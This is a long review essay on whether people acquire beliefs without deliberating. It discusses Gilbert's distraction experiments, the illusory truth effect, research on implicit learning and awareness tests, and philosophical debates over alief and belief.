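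Asking her at each prompt what she has thought about since the last one would catch more, because she would have to remember hours rather than years. But if the prompts mentioned quitting, they would keep reminding her of the question. The researchers should instead ask about her thoughts in general and track her opinion through her behaviour, such as whether she reads job advertisements or signs up for next year's equipment training. If her behaviour shifted mainly in the weeks after she reported wondering whether to leave, forgotten deliberation would be the natural explanation. If it shifted after failed experiments and dull seminars, whether or not she reported such thoughts, that would be evidence for dawning.

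## Whether understanding a statement already means believing it

On the Spinozan theory, people acquire beliefs without deliberation all the time, as fast as they can read. A commuter who sees a notice that the 8:10 isn't running believes it as soon as she understands it, and can only ask afterwards whether it is out of date. Most people would instead say that she reads the notice, wonders whether to trust it, and then believes it or doesn't.

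### Two models of reading a sentence

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, turned these descriptions into two models of the mind, which they named after Descartes and Spinoza. On the Cartesian model, a person deals with a new statement in three steps:

1. She understands it, without yet taking it to be true or false.
2. She assesses it.
3. She accepts or rejects it, and stores it in memory as true or false.

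On the Spinozan model, acceptance comes at the start:

1. She understands the statement, and in doing so accepts it.
2. She assesses it, if she has the time and attention.
3. If she finds it false, she goes back and rejects it. If she finds it true, she has nothing more to do.

Accepting a statement here just means believing it, not deciding to treat it as true.

Gilbert and his co-authors compare memory to a library. Cartesian librarians put a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one that nobody has read yet. Spinozan librarians tag only the fiction. This saves a lot of work, but a new novel they haven't tagged yet looks just like nonfiction.

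The Spinozan and Cartesian models both predict equally accurate beliefs when nothing interrupts a person's thinking, so testing between them requires an interruption. Suppose that something distracts a person just after she has understood a statement and learned that it is false. On the Spinozan model, she has already accepted the statement and now fails to reject it, so she goes on believing it. Distraction doesn't affect her belief in a true statement, because she accepted it when she understood it. On the Cartesian model, distraction keeps her from either accepting or rejecting a statement, so she should be equally unsure about true and false ones. Only the Spinozan model therefore predicts that distraction will make people believe false statements without making them disbelieve true ones.

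### Gilbert's experiments

In the first experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas tried to learn what they thought was Hopi vocabulary from sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The nouns were nonsense, so nobody could draw on prior knowledge. Each sentence stayed on the screen for eight seconds and, after a pause, was usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word, and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible. At the end, the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

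The second experiment used faces. Women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was genuine or faked. The distraction was to judge whether a tone was high or low. This time the women could only answer "true" or "false". The results of the two experiments look much alike:

| Correct answers | True, no distraction | True, distraction | False, no distraction | False, distraction |
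|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

Distraction made people worse at remembering which statements were false but had no reliable effect on their memory for true ones, as the Spinozan model predicts. But the vocabulary result is less clear than the table suggests. Correct answers about false sentences fell by 20 percentage points, while wrong answers of "true" rose by only 12 (from 21% to 33%), and that rise narrowly missed statistical significance. The other 8 points came from people pressing another button or none.

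Each woman learned about some of the fake smiles before seeing them and about others only afterwards. The women made the same mistake just as often when they were warned first. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people probably can't choose to start from disbelief, even when they know a falsehood is coming. The evidence is limited for such a broad conclusion, since only 18 women took part and each judged just two fake smiles under distraction, one of them with a warning beforehand.

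In the third experiment, which had no tones, thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged sentences about it. They had speed-read some of these sentences about ten seconds earlier without judging them. Speed-reading a false sentence reduced later correct judgments from 83.1% to 75.5%, while speed-reading a true one raised them from 91.6% to 95.9%. When students had judged a false sentence the first time instead of just reading it, they did better on it the second time.

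Pressing a button marked "true" may not be the same as believing something, so Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, looked at what people did with false information. Readers played the judge in a robbery case, and the colour of the print marked which details in the report were false. The false details made the crime look worse in one version and excused it in the other. Digits crawled across the screen as people read, and some readers were distracted by having to watch for the number 5.

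The essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* reports that undistracted readers recommended an average of 7.03 years in prison when the false details were damning and 6.03 when they were excusing. Distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years with the excusing details and nearly twice as long with the damning ones. Time pressure had a similar effect in a further experiment, which asked people how much they liked a student.

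### Forgetting the answer and guessing "true"

A simpler explanation of the vocabulary and face experiments is that distracted people may remember the statement, forget whether it was true, and guess. "True" is a sensible guess, since most of what people tell each other is true.

Gilbert and his co-authors anticipated this and gave two replies. The vocabulary test included some sentences that the students had never seen. When they mistook one of these for an old sentence, they called it false more often than true (8% against 3%), so they didn't seem to favour "true" when guessing. They also took no longer to call a false sentence "true" when a tone had interrupted it, though guessing might be expected to slow them down.

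Neither reply is conclusive. A student who recognises the sentence about twyrins but has forgotten the verdict may guess differently from one who has never seen it. People can also guess quickly.

We can calculate how much guessing could explain. Let d be the chance that a woman remembers whether a smile was genuine, and g the chance that she guesses "true" if she doesn't. She will be right about genuine smiles with probability d + (1 − d)g, and about fake ones with probability d + (1 − d)(1 − g). These probabilities add up to 1 + d. Without distraction, the sum in the face experiment was 0.60 + 0.65, so d was 0.25. With distraction, it was 0.65 + 0.35, so d was 0 and g was 0.65.

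The women may have forgotten every verdict they heard under distraction, including the true ones, and then guessed "true" about two-thirds of the time. Steady scores on true statements are therefore poor evidence that people remembered the verdicts, and the case for the Spinozan model depends on those scores. This doesn't show that the women were guessing, because two unknowns can fit almost any two percentages. The guessing explanation also requires them to lean towards "true" only after distraction, since g is 0.47 without it.

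Later experiments tested the guessing account directly. Street and Kingstone found that distraction increased "true" answers only when people had to choose between "true" and "false". When they could also answer "unsure", the effect disappeared. Gilbert's vocabulary test had a "no information" button, but it was for sentences shown without a verdict, so a student who had forgotten the verdict had no suitable button.

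Nadarevic and Erdfelder used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. In their experiment, Hans made only true statements, Paul made only false ones, and half of Fritz's were true. People who knew this in advance were better at remembering which statements came from Hans and which from Paul than people who knew only the names. They remembered truth and falsity equally well, which suggests that they had stored tags for both true and false statements.

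Researchers at the University of Mannheim then combined this method with distraction. Participants memorised trivia for an imaginary game show, and half of them had to keep responding to pictures of a mother or little brother who was supposedly interrupting. Distraction impaired memory for both "true" and "false" verdicts on the trivia. With Gilbert's invented vocabulary, it impaired memory only for "true" verdicts, the opposite of what the Spinozan model predicts. The Cartesian model doesn't explain that result either, and the researchers suggested that people can tag truths, falsehoods or both, depending on the circumstances.

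Porot and Mandelbaum defend the Spinozan theory in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*. They object that the case for guessing usually rests on studies that did not distract participants, and they consider distraction essential to the test. This is a fair complaint about the experiment with Hans and Paul, but Street and Kingstone did distract their participants, and so did the researchers in Mannheim. Porot and Mandelbaum also cite unpublished work by Asp, in which people's skin responded differently when they misremembered a false sentence as true than when they made the opposite mistake. If that holds up, the two mistakes probably have different causes, but it would not show that the people who made the first mistake had believed the sentence when they read it.

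### Statements that people can check as they read

Readers can't judge whether "a twyrin is a doctor" is plausible, because they don't know what a twyrin is. Real claims usually fit or conflict with something the reader already knows, and the Spinozan effect seems to depend on whether the reader has such knowledge.

One group of psychologists repeated Gilbert's procedure with short descriptions of people. They found his pattern with descriptions that tell readers little when false, such as "this person walks barefoot to work", but not with descriptions such as "this person is liberal". This may be because a reader who learns that the second description is false can simply remember the person as conservative. In *You don't have to believe*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) varied what readers knew. They found the pattern for claims that few people can check, such as that toothpaste contains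 sulphur, but not for claims that most people can reject at once, such as that soft soap is edible.

The most direct challenge comes from a preregistered replication of the vocabulary experiment, *Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022). It added implausible statements to Gilbert's design, and people seemed at first to take these to be false. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (2019), an earlier conference paper by members of the same group, reported that implausible statements reverse the usual mistake, so that people called true ones false more often than they called false ones true.

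A Spinozan could say that people believe an implausible statement for an instant and then reject it, but distraction is supposed to prevent them from rejecting it. Porot and Mandelbaum allow that people in a sceptical frame of mind can reject information quickly and flexibly. They may well be right, and the review *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* also argues that people often reject false information spontaneously. But if rejection can be this easy, distraction is no longer a clear test of whether belief came first.

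Guessing at the end of the experiment can't fully explain the prison terms, because readers didn't have to say whether any detail was true when they chose them. However, distracted readers may have forgotten which details were false and relied on them by mistake. Or they may have remembered the labels but been unable to set aside a bad impression of the robber. To distinguish these explanations, one could look only at readers who can still identify the false details. If their prison terms differ as much as everyone else's, forgetting isn't the cause. An impression that persists when someone knows its basis is false may be an association rather than a belief.

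Even on the Spinozan interpretation, very little in these experiments is unconscious. People saw the statements and the labels, and a student who came to believe that a twyrin is a doctor could report it by pressing "true", so this isn't a belief she holds while sincerely denying it. She was unaware only of the step of accepting the sentence, if there was one, and perhaps of how the distraction affected her.

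### Can anyone consider a claim without believing it?

In *Thinking is Believing*, Mandelbaum (2013) goes further than the experiments do, claiming that the mind is built so that people cannot entertain a thought that could be true or false without believing it. The claim covers what people imagine as well as what they hear, and includes unconscious thoughts. He offers it as a model worth investigating and does not claim to have proved it.

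On this view, accepting a statement is automatic and need not be conscious, while endorsing it is a conscious choice. So a commuter who laughs at the suggestion that the bus company bribes its inspectors has still believed it. Mandelbaum concedes that this means people believe a great many contradictions. For example, someone wondering whether the 8:10 bus has left has to think that it has and that it hasn't, so she would believe both.

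Some of Mandelbaum's evidence comes from a study in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some participants that they had done very well (24 right out of 25, say) and others that they had done badly. They then admitted that they had invented the scores, but the participants still judged their ability by them. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff got the same result even when they warned people in advance that the scores would be bogus, which suggests that the effect isn't just due to beliefs being hard to give up. Mandelbaum infers that the participants couldn't help believing the scores. But the scores might have influenced their estimates without being believed, much as an arbitrary number can shift someone's guess about the length of a river.

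He also cites personality questionnaires. People who tend to answer "yes" to everything answer fastest, and in another study people said "yes" more often while they had to pick out piano notes from background music. This fits the idea that acceptance takes no effort. But a bored participant can also tick "yes" without forming any view of herself, so the answers are weak evidence about belief.

The main difficulty is whether a momentary thought counts as a belief. If degrees of belief work like betting odds, the commuter can't be more than 50% confident both that the bus has left and that it hasn't. Mandelbaum avoids this problem by measuring a belief's strength by its resistance to contrary evidence. But the thought that the bus has left may disappear as soon as she sees the bus at the stop, so by that measure it was extremely weak. Yet he also holds that entertaining a thought raises a person's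 confidence enough to affect what she does, given suitable desires. People consider many possibilities each day without acting on them or drawing conclusions from them. He can say that they reject these possibilities very quickly, but the experiments don't establish that they believed them first.

Levy and Mandelbaum argue that if people believe whatever they entertain, they are morally obliged to consider the risk of acquiring unjustified or immoral beliefs before they expose themselves to a claim. One can doubt this even if belief is automatic. A historian who reads racist pamphlets and rejects each claim a moment later has done nothing obviously wrong. The advice makes more sense for claims that people meet often and seldom stop to reject, but there it would be good advice whether or not the Spinozan theory is true.

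Another disagreement is about evolution. Hugo Mercier argues that human communication could not have evolved unless listeners were good at screening out lies and mistakes. Porot and Mandelbaum reply that animals had beliefs long before anyone could talk, and got them mostly from perception, which is usually accurate. A system that accepted everything by default would have worked well for them, and the ability to reject claims could have evolved later. This history is plausible, but it leaves open whether adults now use that later ability before or after they accept a claim.

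Porot and Mandelbaum have better evidence from fact checks, which correct misinformation more effectively when they come after a false headline than when they appear alongside it. They explain that a reader busy taking in a startling headline has little attention left for rejecting it. But a later fact check may be easier to remember, whether or not the reader believed the headline at first.

### Repetition

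People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true if they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it since 1977. According to Porot and Mandelbaum, it occurs with conspiracy theories, with claims that people know to be false, and even with "The Earth is a perfect square". They also report that seeing a fake news story once before roughly doubled the number of people who called it true, even though the story had carried a warning.

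They think the simplest explanation is that exposure to information causes belief. But everyone who rates a statement has just read and understood it, including people seeing it for the first time, so on the Spinozan theory they all believed it. The effect is a difference between reading a statement twice and reading it once, so it can't show that one reading is enough for belief. To explain the effect, a Spinozan has to add that each exposure strengthens the belief. A common alternative is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. The same explanation might account for some of the glark results, since the students had speed-read those sentences ten seconds before judging them.

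The size of the effect also matters. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that repetition raises the average rating of "The Earth is a perfect square" from 1.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Hardly anyone has come to believe it. Similarly, if the share of people who believe a statement doubled from 5% to 10%, nine in ten would still be unconvinced. But if the ratings reflect confidence, people's degrees of belief have still risen without anyone weighing a reason. This effect is more relevant to the commuter than the Spinozan theory is, because small increases can add up over months.

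Repetition is sometimes a good guide. If three colleagues each see a different late bus and mention it, their reports are three pieces of evidence. If all three saw the same bus, the second and third reports add very little. To tell these cases apart, the commuter has to remember where each report came from, and the running estimate described earlier keeps no such record. After ten buses it stood at 0.4, with a count of 20. One more late bus should raise it to 9/21, or about 0.43. If she counts the same bus once for each colleague who mentions it, the estimate rises to 11/23, or about 0.48, and she can't detect the mistake from the two stored numbers.

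## Learning from evidence one has not noticed, and whether the result is a belief

People in the experiments on repetition had at least read the statements. Many psychologists think that people also learn from regularities they never notice. For example, the 8:10 might tend to be late on days when the stop is crowded, and the commuter might come to expect a delay on those days without realising that the crowd has anything to do with it. Psychologists call this implicit learning, meaning that someone picks up a regularity without trying to and can't report it afterwards. If it happens, it is a clear case of updating without deliberation, since people can't deliberate about a regularity they are unaware of. But the experiments are hard to interpret, and even a successful one leaves open whether people end up with a belief or just a habit.

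### What an experiment has to show

An experiment on implicit learning needs two results. People's behaviour must show that they have learned something, and a separate test must show that they aren't aware of it. The second result is much harder to get. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review from 2014, give four criteria for a good test of awareness:

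1. Reliability. The answers shouldn't depend on things that have no effect on the behaviour, such as a wish to make a good impression.
2. Relevance. The questions should cover only information that the behaviour depends on.
3. Immediacy. People should answer during the task, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
4. Sensitivity. People should have the same cues in front of them when they answer as when they acted.

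A researcher who phones the commuter in December to ask why she left home early one day in October ignores most of this advice. By then the commuter may have forgotten, or may prefer an answer that makes her sound observant, and she isn't looking at the stop when she answers. It would be fairer to show her, on the day she left early, photographs of the stop crowded and empty, and ask when she would expect a delay.

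Relevance is the easiest criterion to overlook. In one popular task, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules about which letter can come next. Later they can tell which new strings follow the rules, although they can't state them. Newell and Shanks cite several studies in which people seemed to judge a new string by its similarity to whole strings they remembered, or to rely on much smaller rules of their own. Success at the task may therefore not reflect unconscious knowledge of the hidden rules, and someone who says "it looked like one of the earlier ones" may be accurately describing what she did.

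They also warn against looking too far back for the cause. A diner may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, and she may believe this because her mother once told her it contains iron. Even if she has forgotten the remark, she knows why she ordered the spinach.

Newell and Shanks reviewed three large areas of research on decisions and found little good evidence that people were unaware of what they were responding to, what it predicted or how they used it.

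### Why failing an awareness test proves little

Researchers often conclude that learning was unconscious because the participants, as a group, didn't score significantly above chance on an awareness test. But small experiments often miss real effects.

In *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* (2022), Vicente-Conesa, Giménez-Fernández and colleagues examined a task in which people look for the one odd shape among eight figures, such as a diamond among circles. On some trials, one of the other figures has a distracting colour. Without telling participants, the researchers put this figure in the same place on 65% of those trials. People learned to ignore that place, and answered about 80 milliseconds faster when the coloured figure was there than when it was elsewhere. Earlier experiments with this task had used 23 people on average, and most of those experiments had reported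 that participants didn't know where the coloured figure usually appeared. Vicente-Conesa and colleagues recruited 80 people for each of theirs.

A small sample can easily miss real awareness. Suppose people have some awareness, and their average score on the awareness test is 0.3 standard deviations above chance. With 23 people, an ordinary significance test would detect this only about 28% of the time, so about seven in ten laboratories would wrongly conclude that people had no awareness. With 80 people, the significance test would detect it about 75% of the time.

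Pooling the results of many small experiments avoids this problem. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks did so in 2016 for a task called contextual cuing, in which people search for a tilted T among L shapes and get faster at repeated arrangements. In most individual experiments, people could not reliably tell the old arrangements from new ones. But Vicente-Conesa and colleagues report that in meta-analyses and larger studies, people have scored above chance when the test is sensitive enough and there are enough participants.

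Another common strategy is to remove everyone who passes the awareness test and show that the rest still learned. This works only if the test sorts people accurately. Suppose 100 people all half-remember where the coloured figure usually appeared, so that each has a 40% chance of picking the right place out of eight, compared with 12.5% for a guess. About 40 of them pick it, and the researcher removes them as "aware". The 60 who remain knew just as much but were unlucky. Vicente-Conesa and colleagues therefore planned to check whether wrong choices tended to be near the right place, as they should be if people had some idea of it.

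An unreliable test also makes it harder to find a correlation between awareness and learning. In contextual cuing, how well people recognise the old arrangements usually doesn't predict how much faster they have become. Defenders of unconscious learning count this as evidence for their view. But if the recognition scores are mostly noise, the correlation would be weak even if the learning depended entirely on awareness.

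These findings mean that most of the failed awareness tests are weak evidence of unconscious learning, but they don't show that the learning was conscious. An average slightly above chance might come from a few people who worked out the pattern while everyone else learned it unconsciously.

### Learning a sequence of key presses

In a typical sequence-learning experiment, people press the key that matches each stimulus on a screen, and nobody tells them that the stimuli follow a fixed order. They get faster with practice and slow down when the order changes, so they have learned something about the original order, although many can't report it.

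Esser, Lustig and Haider (2021), in *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning*, describe two ways to test such people without relying on a verbal report. One is to ask them to produce the sequence and then a new one that avoids it. People with conscious knowledge can do both, but those whose knowledge is unconscious tend to keep producing parts of the old sequence when trying to avoid it. The other is to have people bet on their next response. Those with only implicit knowledge often respond correctly but bet low.

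Some participants become aware of the sequence, and their reaction times often drop suddenly when they do. On one theory, the implicit knowledge gradually becomes strong enough to be conscious. Esser and colleagues prefer a theory on which the person notices something odd about her own behaviour, such as pressing the right key before the stimulus appears, and looks for an explanation. In one experiment, people found the sequence more often when the timing of the task allowed them to press early. In another, pressing early didn't help them find it if they had a simpler explanation for doing so, such as a lapse of attention. After such a surprise, people learned a new sequence just as well as the one they had practised.

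That last result suggests that the skill they had gained with the old sequence did not help them work it out. If so, practice gave them a reason to investigate but not the answer. What they had learned sped up their responses, but they could not use it as a premise in reasoning.

*Why decision making may not require awareness*, a reply to Newell and Shanks by McLaren, Dunn and colleagues, describes a different kind of evidence. People learned by trial and error which of two keys to press for green squares that differed slightly in brightness (or, in a later version, in hue). They then saw squares that varied much more widely. Those who could say that brightness mattered did better the more extreme the square was, while those who couldn't did best with squares a little beyond the training squares and less well with extreme ones. Pigeons also show this second pattern, which is called peak shift.

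McLaren and colleagues admit that their awareness test wasn't sensitive enough to satisfy Newell and Shanks. They argue that the people who failed the test behaved differently from those who passed, and that anyone who attributes the pigeon-like pattern in humans to conscious thought needs another explanation for pigeons. The difference in behavior is good evidence that the two groups were doing different things. It is less clear that one group was doing something unconscious, since a person who thinks "this looks like the ones that went on the left" might also do worse with squares unlike any she has seen.

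### Learning how common something is

Beliefs about how often something happens, such as how often a bus is late, are an obvious candidate for implicit learning. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, Wismer and Bohil (2017) tested whether people need time to think in order to learn such frequencies.

In one experiment, 84 students acted as doctors and diagnosed each patient with disease A or disease B, based on a test result shown as a bar on a screen. Patients with B had taller bars on average (120.5 units against 99.5, with a standard deviation of 21), but the two groups overlapped a lot. The diseases were equally common during a warm-up. Then A became three times as common as B, and nobody told the students.

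Half the students learned by pressing a key for their diagnosis and then seeing the answer. The others just watched the bars and the answers. According to the theory behind the experiment, implicit learning works by connecting feedback with a movement, so only watching should disrupt it. After each answer, the students also had to memorise four digits. Half of each group got the digits immediately, to stop them from thinking about the answer, and the other half got them two and a half seconds later. There were five rounds, each with 60 training patients and 60 test patients.

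The measure of learning, β, is how many times more likely a bar must be under disease B than under disease A before the student diagnoses B. When the diseases are equally common, the best value is 1. When A is three times as common, it is 3. These were the averages in the last round:

| | Digits immediately | Digits after 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed keys | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| Only watched | 1.29 | 1.16 |

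Students who pressed keys learned more, and the digits made no reliable difference. A second experiment, with 140 students in the analysis, gave similar results. Students who pressed keys got 69% of their diagnoses right, compared with 62% for those who watched, and the timing of the digits again made little difference.

No group learned much. When the two diseases are equally common, the best dividing line is a bar height of 110. Disease A was three times as common, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at height x is (x − 110)/21, so the line should have moved to 110 + 21 × ln 3, or about 133. By the last round, the students who pressed keys had moved it to roughly 121, and those who watched had moved it to 114. Someone who ignored the bars and always answered "A" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

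The experiments support the idea that people can learn frequencies without stopping to think about each case. In the first one, a model that ignored the diseases' frequencies fitted more of the key-pressers who had time to think than of those who didn't. But Wismer and Bohil didn't ask the students whether one disease was more common, so the results don't show whether they were aware of it. The students got about 95% of the digit questions right, and may have had enough attention left to think "it's usually A". Those who only watched also had less practice at pressing keys, which the test required.

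### The card game

The best-known evidence for unconscious learning in decisions comes from the Iowa gambling task, in which players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay large prizes but have penalties large enough to lose players money in the long run, while the other two pay smaller prizes but make money overall. In 1997, Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly when about to choose from them, before they could say what was wrong with those decks.

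Maia and McClelland repeated the task in 2004 and asked players more specific questions. As soon as players began to choose well, they could say which decks were good and roughly what each would pay in the long run. Newell and Shanks take this to mean that conscious knowledge drives the choices.

The philosophers Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers, in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, give several reasons to doubt this. A player might choose by how she feels about each deck, and only work out that a deck is good when someone asks her, perhaps by consulting the same feeling. People with damage to a region at the front of the brain that represents emotion keep choosing badly even when they know what each deck tends to pay. This suggests that knowing the payoffs isn't enough for good choices, although the damage may also disrupt whatever normally turns knowledge into action.

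Ogilvie and Carruthers also point out that a player who knows roughly what each deck pays must have kept some kind of running total, and that players are unlikely to be aware of calculating it. If this is right, Maia and McClelland's players may have been fully aware of the cards and of their opinion of the decks, but not of the calculation that led from one to the other. The running estimate for the late buses works the same way. So even if Newell and Shanks are right that people know why they choose a deck, part of the updating is probably still unconscious.

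McLaren and colleagues cite one of their own experiments with a version of the card game. They used Maia and McClelland's strict questions and found that people learned to make good choices before they could explain them. But they acknowledge that the experiment had low statistical power, so it may have failed to detect the players' awareness.

### Can someone pass an awareness test unconsciously?

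The same dispute arises about experts. When researchers ask experts how much weight they give each piece of evidence, the answers often don't match their decisions. But experts who are shown several sets of weights can pick out their own quite accurately. Newell and Shanks conclude that the experts are aware of their strategy. Ogilvie and Carruthers reply that seeing the right set may trigger an implicit memory of having used it, so the expert can pick it without having been aware of it when deciding. People can likewise form implicit memories of images shown too briefly to see consciously, and these memories affect how they respond to later tasks.

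This is a fair objection to treating every correct answer as a sign of awareness, but it can go too far. If correct answers may come from implicit knowledge and wrong answers show that the knowledge was implicit, no test could count against unconscious learning. Defenders of unconscious learning therefore need to say what evidence would change their minds. Asking people to bet on their answers might help, because someone drawing on an implicit memory should often be right without being confident. The two philosophers suggest prompting people at irregular intervals during the task to report whatever is on their minds.

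McLaren and colleagues worry, though, that people who are repeatedly asked about their strategy will adopt a conscious one, even if they would otherwise have learned unconsciously. Newell and Shanks cite an experiment in which such questions made no difference to performance. Their critics note that this is itself a null result, and that people can reach the same score in different ways.

### Coming to like something without noticing why

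These experiments tested learning about facts, such as where a figure appears or what a deck pays. Likes and dislikes may be easier to change unconsciously. In 2001, Michael Olson and Russell Fazio asked people to watch a stream of images and press a key when they saw a target. Among the other images, one cartoon character kept appearing with pleasant words and pictures and another with unpleasant ones. People later preferred the first character, although they didn't report noticing the pairings.

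The preference also showed up on the implicit association test, a common measure of implicit attitudes. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures using two keys. People are usually faster when things they associate, such as flowers and pleasant words, share a key.

A 2021 multi-laboratory replication by Moran and colleagues had far more participants than the original experiment. The researchers found a small preference when they excluded "aware" people by the original criterion, but no reliable preference when they used other criteria. The original criterion may have left in some people who had noticed the pairings. It is also possible that the effect is real but very small, and that the stricter criteria removed some people who were unaware. Either way, the original experiment is now poor evidence that unnoticed pairings change what people like.

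Even if the original result had held up, someone who likes a cartoon character for no reason she can name needn't believe anything new about it. Whether an implicit attitude is a belief is a separate question from how the person acquired it.

### The glass walkway and the closed bridge

Philosophers have studied this question using cases in which people say one thing and do another. Two of the most discussed cases involve a walkway and a bridge.

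The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Many visitors sincerely say that it is safe but still tremble when they walk on it. Schwitzgebel gives another example, in which Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and at once realises that he will need another route. He drives towards the bridge anyway the next morning, and again the day after. He also forgets to allow extra time, and gets his spouse to pick up the dry cleaning even though the new route would take him right past the cleaner's.

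Neither case involves unnoticed evidence, since the visitor can see the drop and Ben knows his usual route to work. The state that makes the visitor tremble and sends Ben the wrong way is puzzling because it guides behaviour, as a belief does, but conflicts with what the person would say if asked.

One answer is that both people have contradictory beliefs. Ben believes that the bridge is closed and also that it is open, so his driving has an ordinary explanation: he wants to get to work and thinks the bridge will take him there. But Ben treats the question as settled. If a colleague asks about the bridge, he says that it is closed and doesn't feel torn. The visitor's case is harder for this answer to explain, because someone who believed that the glass was about to give way wouldn't lead her children onto it.

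On a more careful version of this view, people store their beliefs in separate fragments, and different situations call up different ones. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend an account of this kind. The email might be in a fragment that Ben consults when he talks about the bridge, and his old route in one that he consults when he gets into the car. He never notices the contradiction because he doesn't have both in mind at once. This explanation fits Ben well, and it predicts that a note on the dashboard would stop him from taking the old route. The walkway is harder to explain this way, because the visitor can tremble while she is telling herself that the glass will hold. The two states are active together, and reminding her of the engineering doesn't help much.

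### Alief

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) proposed that such behaviour comes from another kind of state, which she called alief. An alief is a cluster of associations that includes a way of seeing the situation, a feeling and a tendency to act. The visitor on the walkway believes that she is safe, but her alief might be roughly "a long drop, frightening, get back". Features of the surroundings set off the alief, whether or not the person is conscious of it. It then produces behaviour on its own, whereas a belief would have to combine with a desire.

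Gendler does not call this a belief, mainly because beliefs change at once when a person's overall evidence changes. If the staff told the visitor that the glass had cracked, she would immediately stop saying that she was safe. But their assurances that it hasn't cracked do not reduce her trembling.

In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne objects that what people say often follows the evidence no better than the rest of their behaviour does. For example, a student reads watertight proofs about infinite sets several times before he believes their conclusions. A meat-eater changes his mind about the industry when he visits a slaughterhouse, though he had already heard about everything he sees there. A baseball fielder can't say where a ball will land but runs to the right place, so his behaviour follows the evidence better than what he says. Marley-Payne concludes that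 sensitivity to evidence doesn't distinguish what people say from what guides the rest of their behaviour.

His examples show that immediate revision is too strict a requirement for belief, but not that the visitor's trembling is a belief, because a state can respond to some evidence without being one. A person's fear of heights may fade after many harmless walks, as a belief in danger would, even if she never thought she was in danger.

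Other critics doubt that alief is needed at all. Thompson, in *Believe It or Not*, argues that the reasons for adding one new belief-like state would justify adding many more, and that belief and the other familiar categories are enough. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, similarly use familiar feelings to explain Gendler's own examples. They attribute people's refusal to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces to disgust, which often persists despite what we know about hygiene, and the canyon visitor's reaction to fear.

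Ben is driving out of habit, so an ordinary word describes his behavior too. Fear and disgust don't explain it, since he isn't afraid of the new route.

### Whether belief is too narrow a category

Crane and Farkas conclude more generally that philosophers who discuss these cases usually ask which belief the person really has, and so overlook what she likes, fears or wants. Someone on a hiring committee who keeps choosing men may think that women are less able. Or he may think that women are equally able but feel more comfortable with men. In the second case, his decisions would be just as unfair, but an argument about women's abilities would not change them.

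They also deny that the unconscious mind has to divide into beliefs and desires. A person has many dispositions to act, feel and speak. When we say that she believes something, we are describing these dispositions with a simplified model, as a scientist might describe a messy physical system. They imagine Sally, who knows how farmers treat dairy cows and is sure that cows can suffer, but buys milk for her children anyway and sometimes picks the carton with the reassuring label. If Sally tries to work out whether she believes that buying milk is wrong, she may conclude that she does or that she doesn't. On their view, there may be no fact about whether she has discovered an old belief or formed a new one.

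Crane and Farkas's account would matter for the commuter and for Emily, the doctoral student. If it is right, the question of exactly when a belief changed may sometimes have no answer, because nothing as definite as that belief existed until the person put it into words. The account is less helpful when a person's dispositions are orderly. The commuter leaves early, expects delays and warns her colleague, so it would be odd to say that her belief about the bus is only a convenient way of modelling a confused mind.

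Schwitzgebel's view is close to theirs. He holds that Ben is somewhere between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed, like a person who affirms racial equality but doesn't live by it. In a 2010 blog post, *knowledge is capacity belief tendency*, he adds that Ben still knows the bridge is closed even while he drives towards it, because he has the information and has only failed to use it. Aaron Zimmerman thinks Ben believes it is closed, since nobody would call him ignorant or try to convince him with arguments. Schwitzgebel replies that we might well tell Ben off for stupidly thinking the bridge was open, and remind him of the email.

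The walkway and the bridge probably need different answers. In each case, it helps to ask whether the person relies on the conflicting state when she plans something new. If Ben tells a friend across the river that he will be there in five minutes, he is using "the bridge is open" as a premise, so it is reasonable to say that he believes it, at least for the moment. If he only turns left at the usual junction, habit is enough to explain the turn. Similarly, trembling alone would not show that the visitor or the frightened air passenger holds a conflicting belief.

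### Do implicit attitudes respond to reasons?

If implicit attitudes are beliefs, they should usually change when someone hears a good reason to change them. Experiments on fear have had mixed results. After people have learned to expect a shock when they see a certain image, researchers can tell them that there will be no more shocks. Smith, Moutoussis and Bilek report in *Simulating the computational mechanisms of cognitive and behavioral psychotherapeutic interventions* (2021) that this is often quite effective at reducing fear. In some cases, though, the image still makes people tense even though they know no shock is coming.

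Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed millions of implicit association tests taken on a public website since 2007. Over about a decade, the average preferences for straight over gay people and for white over black people shrank. Preferences for young over old people and for people without disabilities hardly changed.

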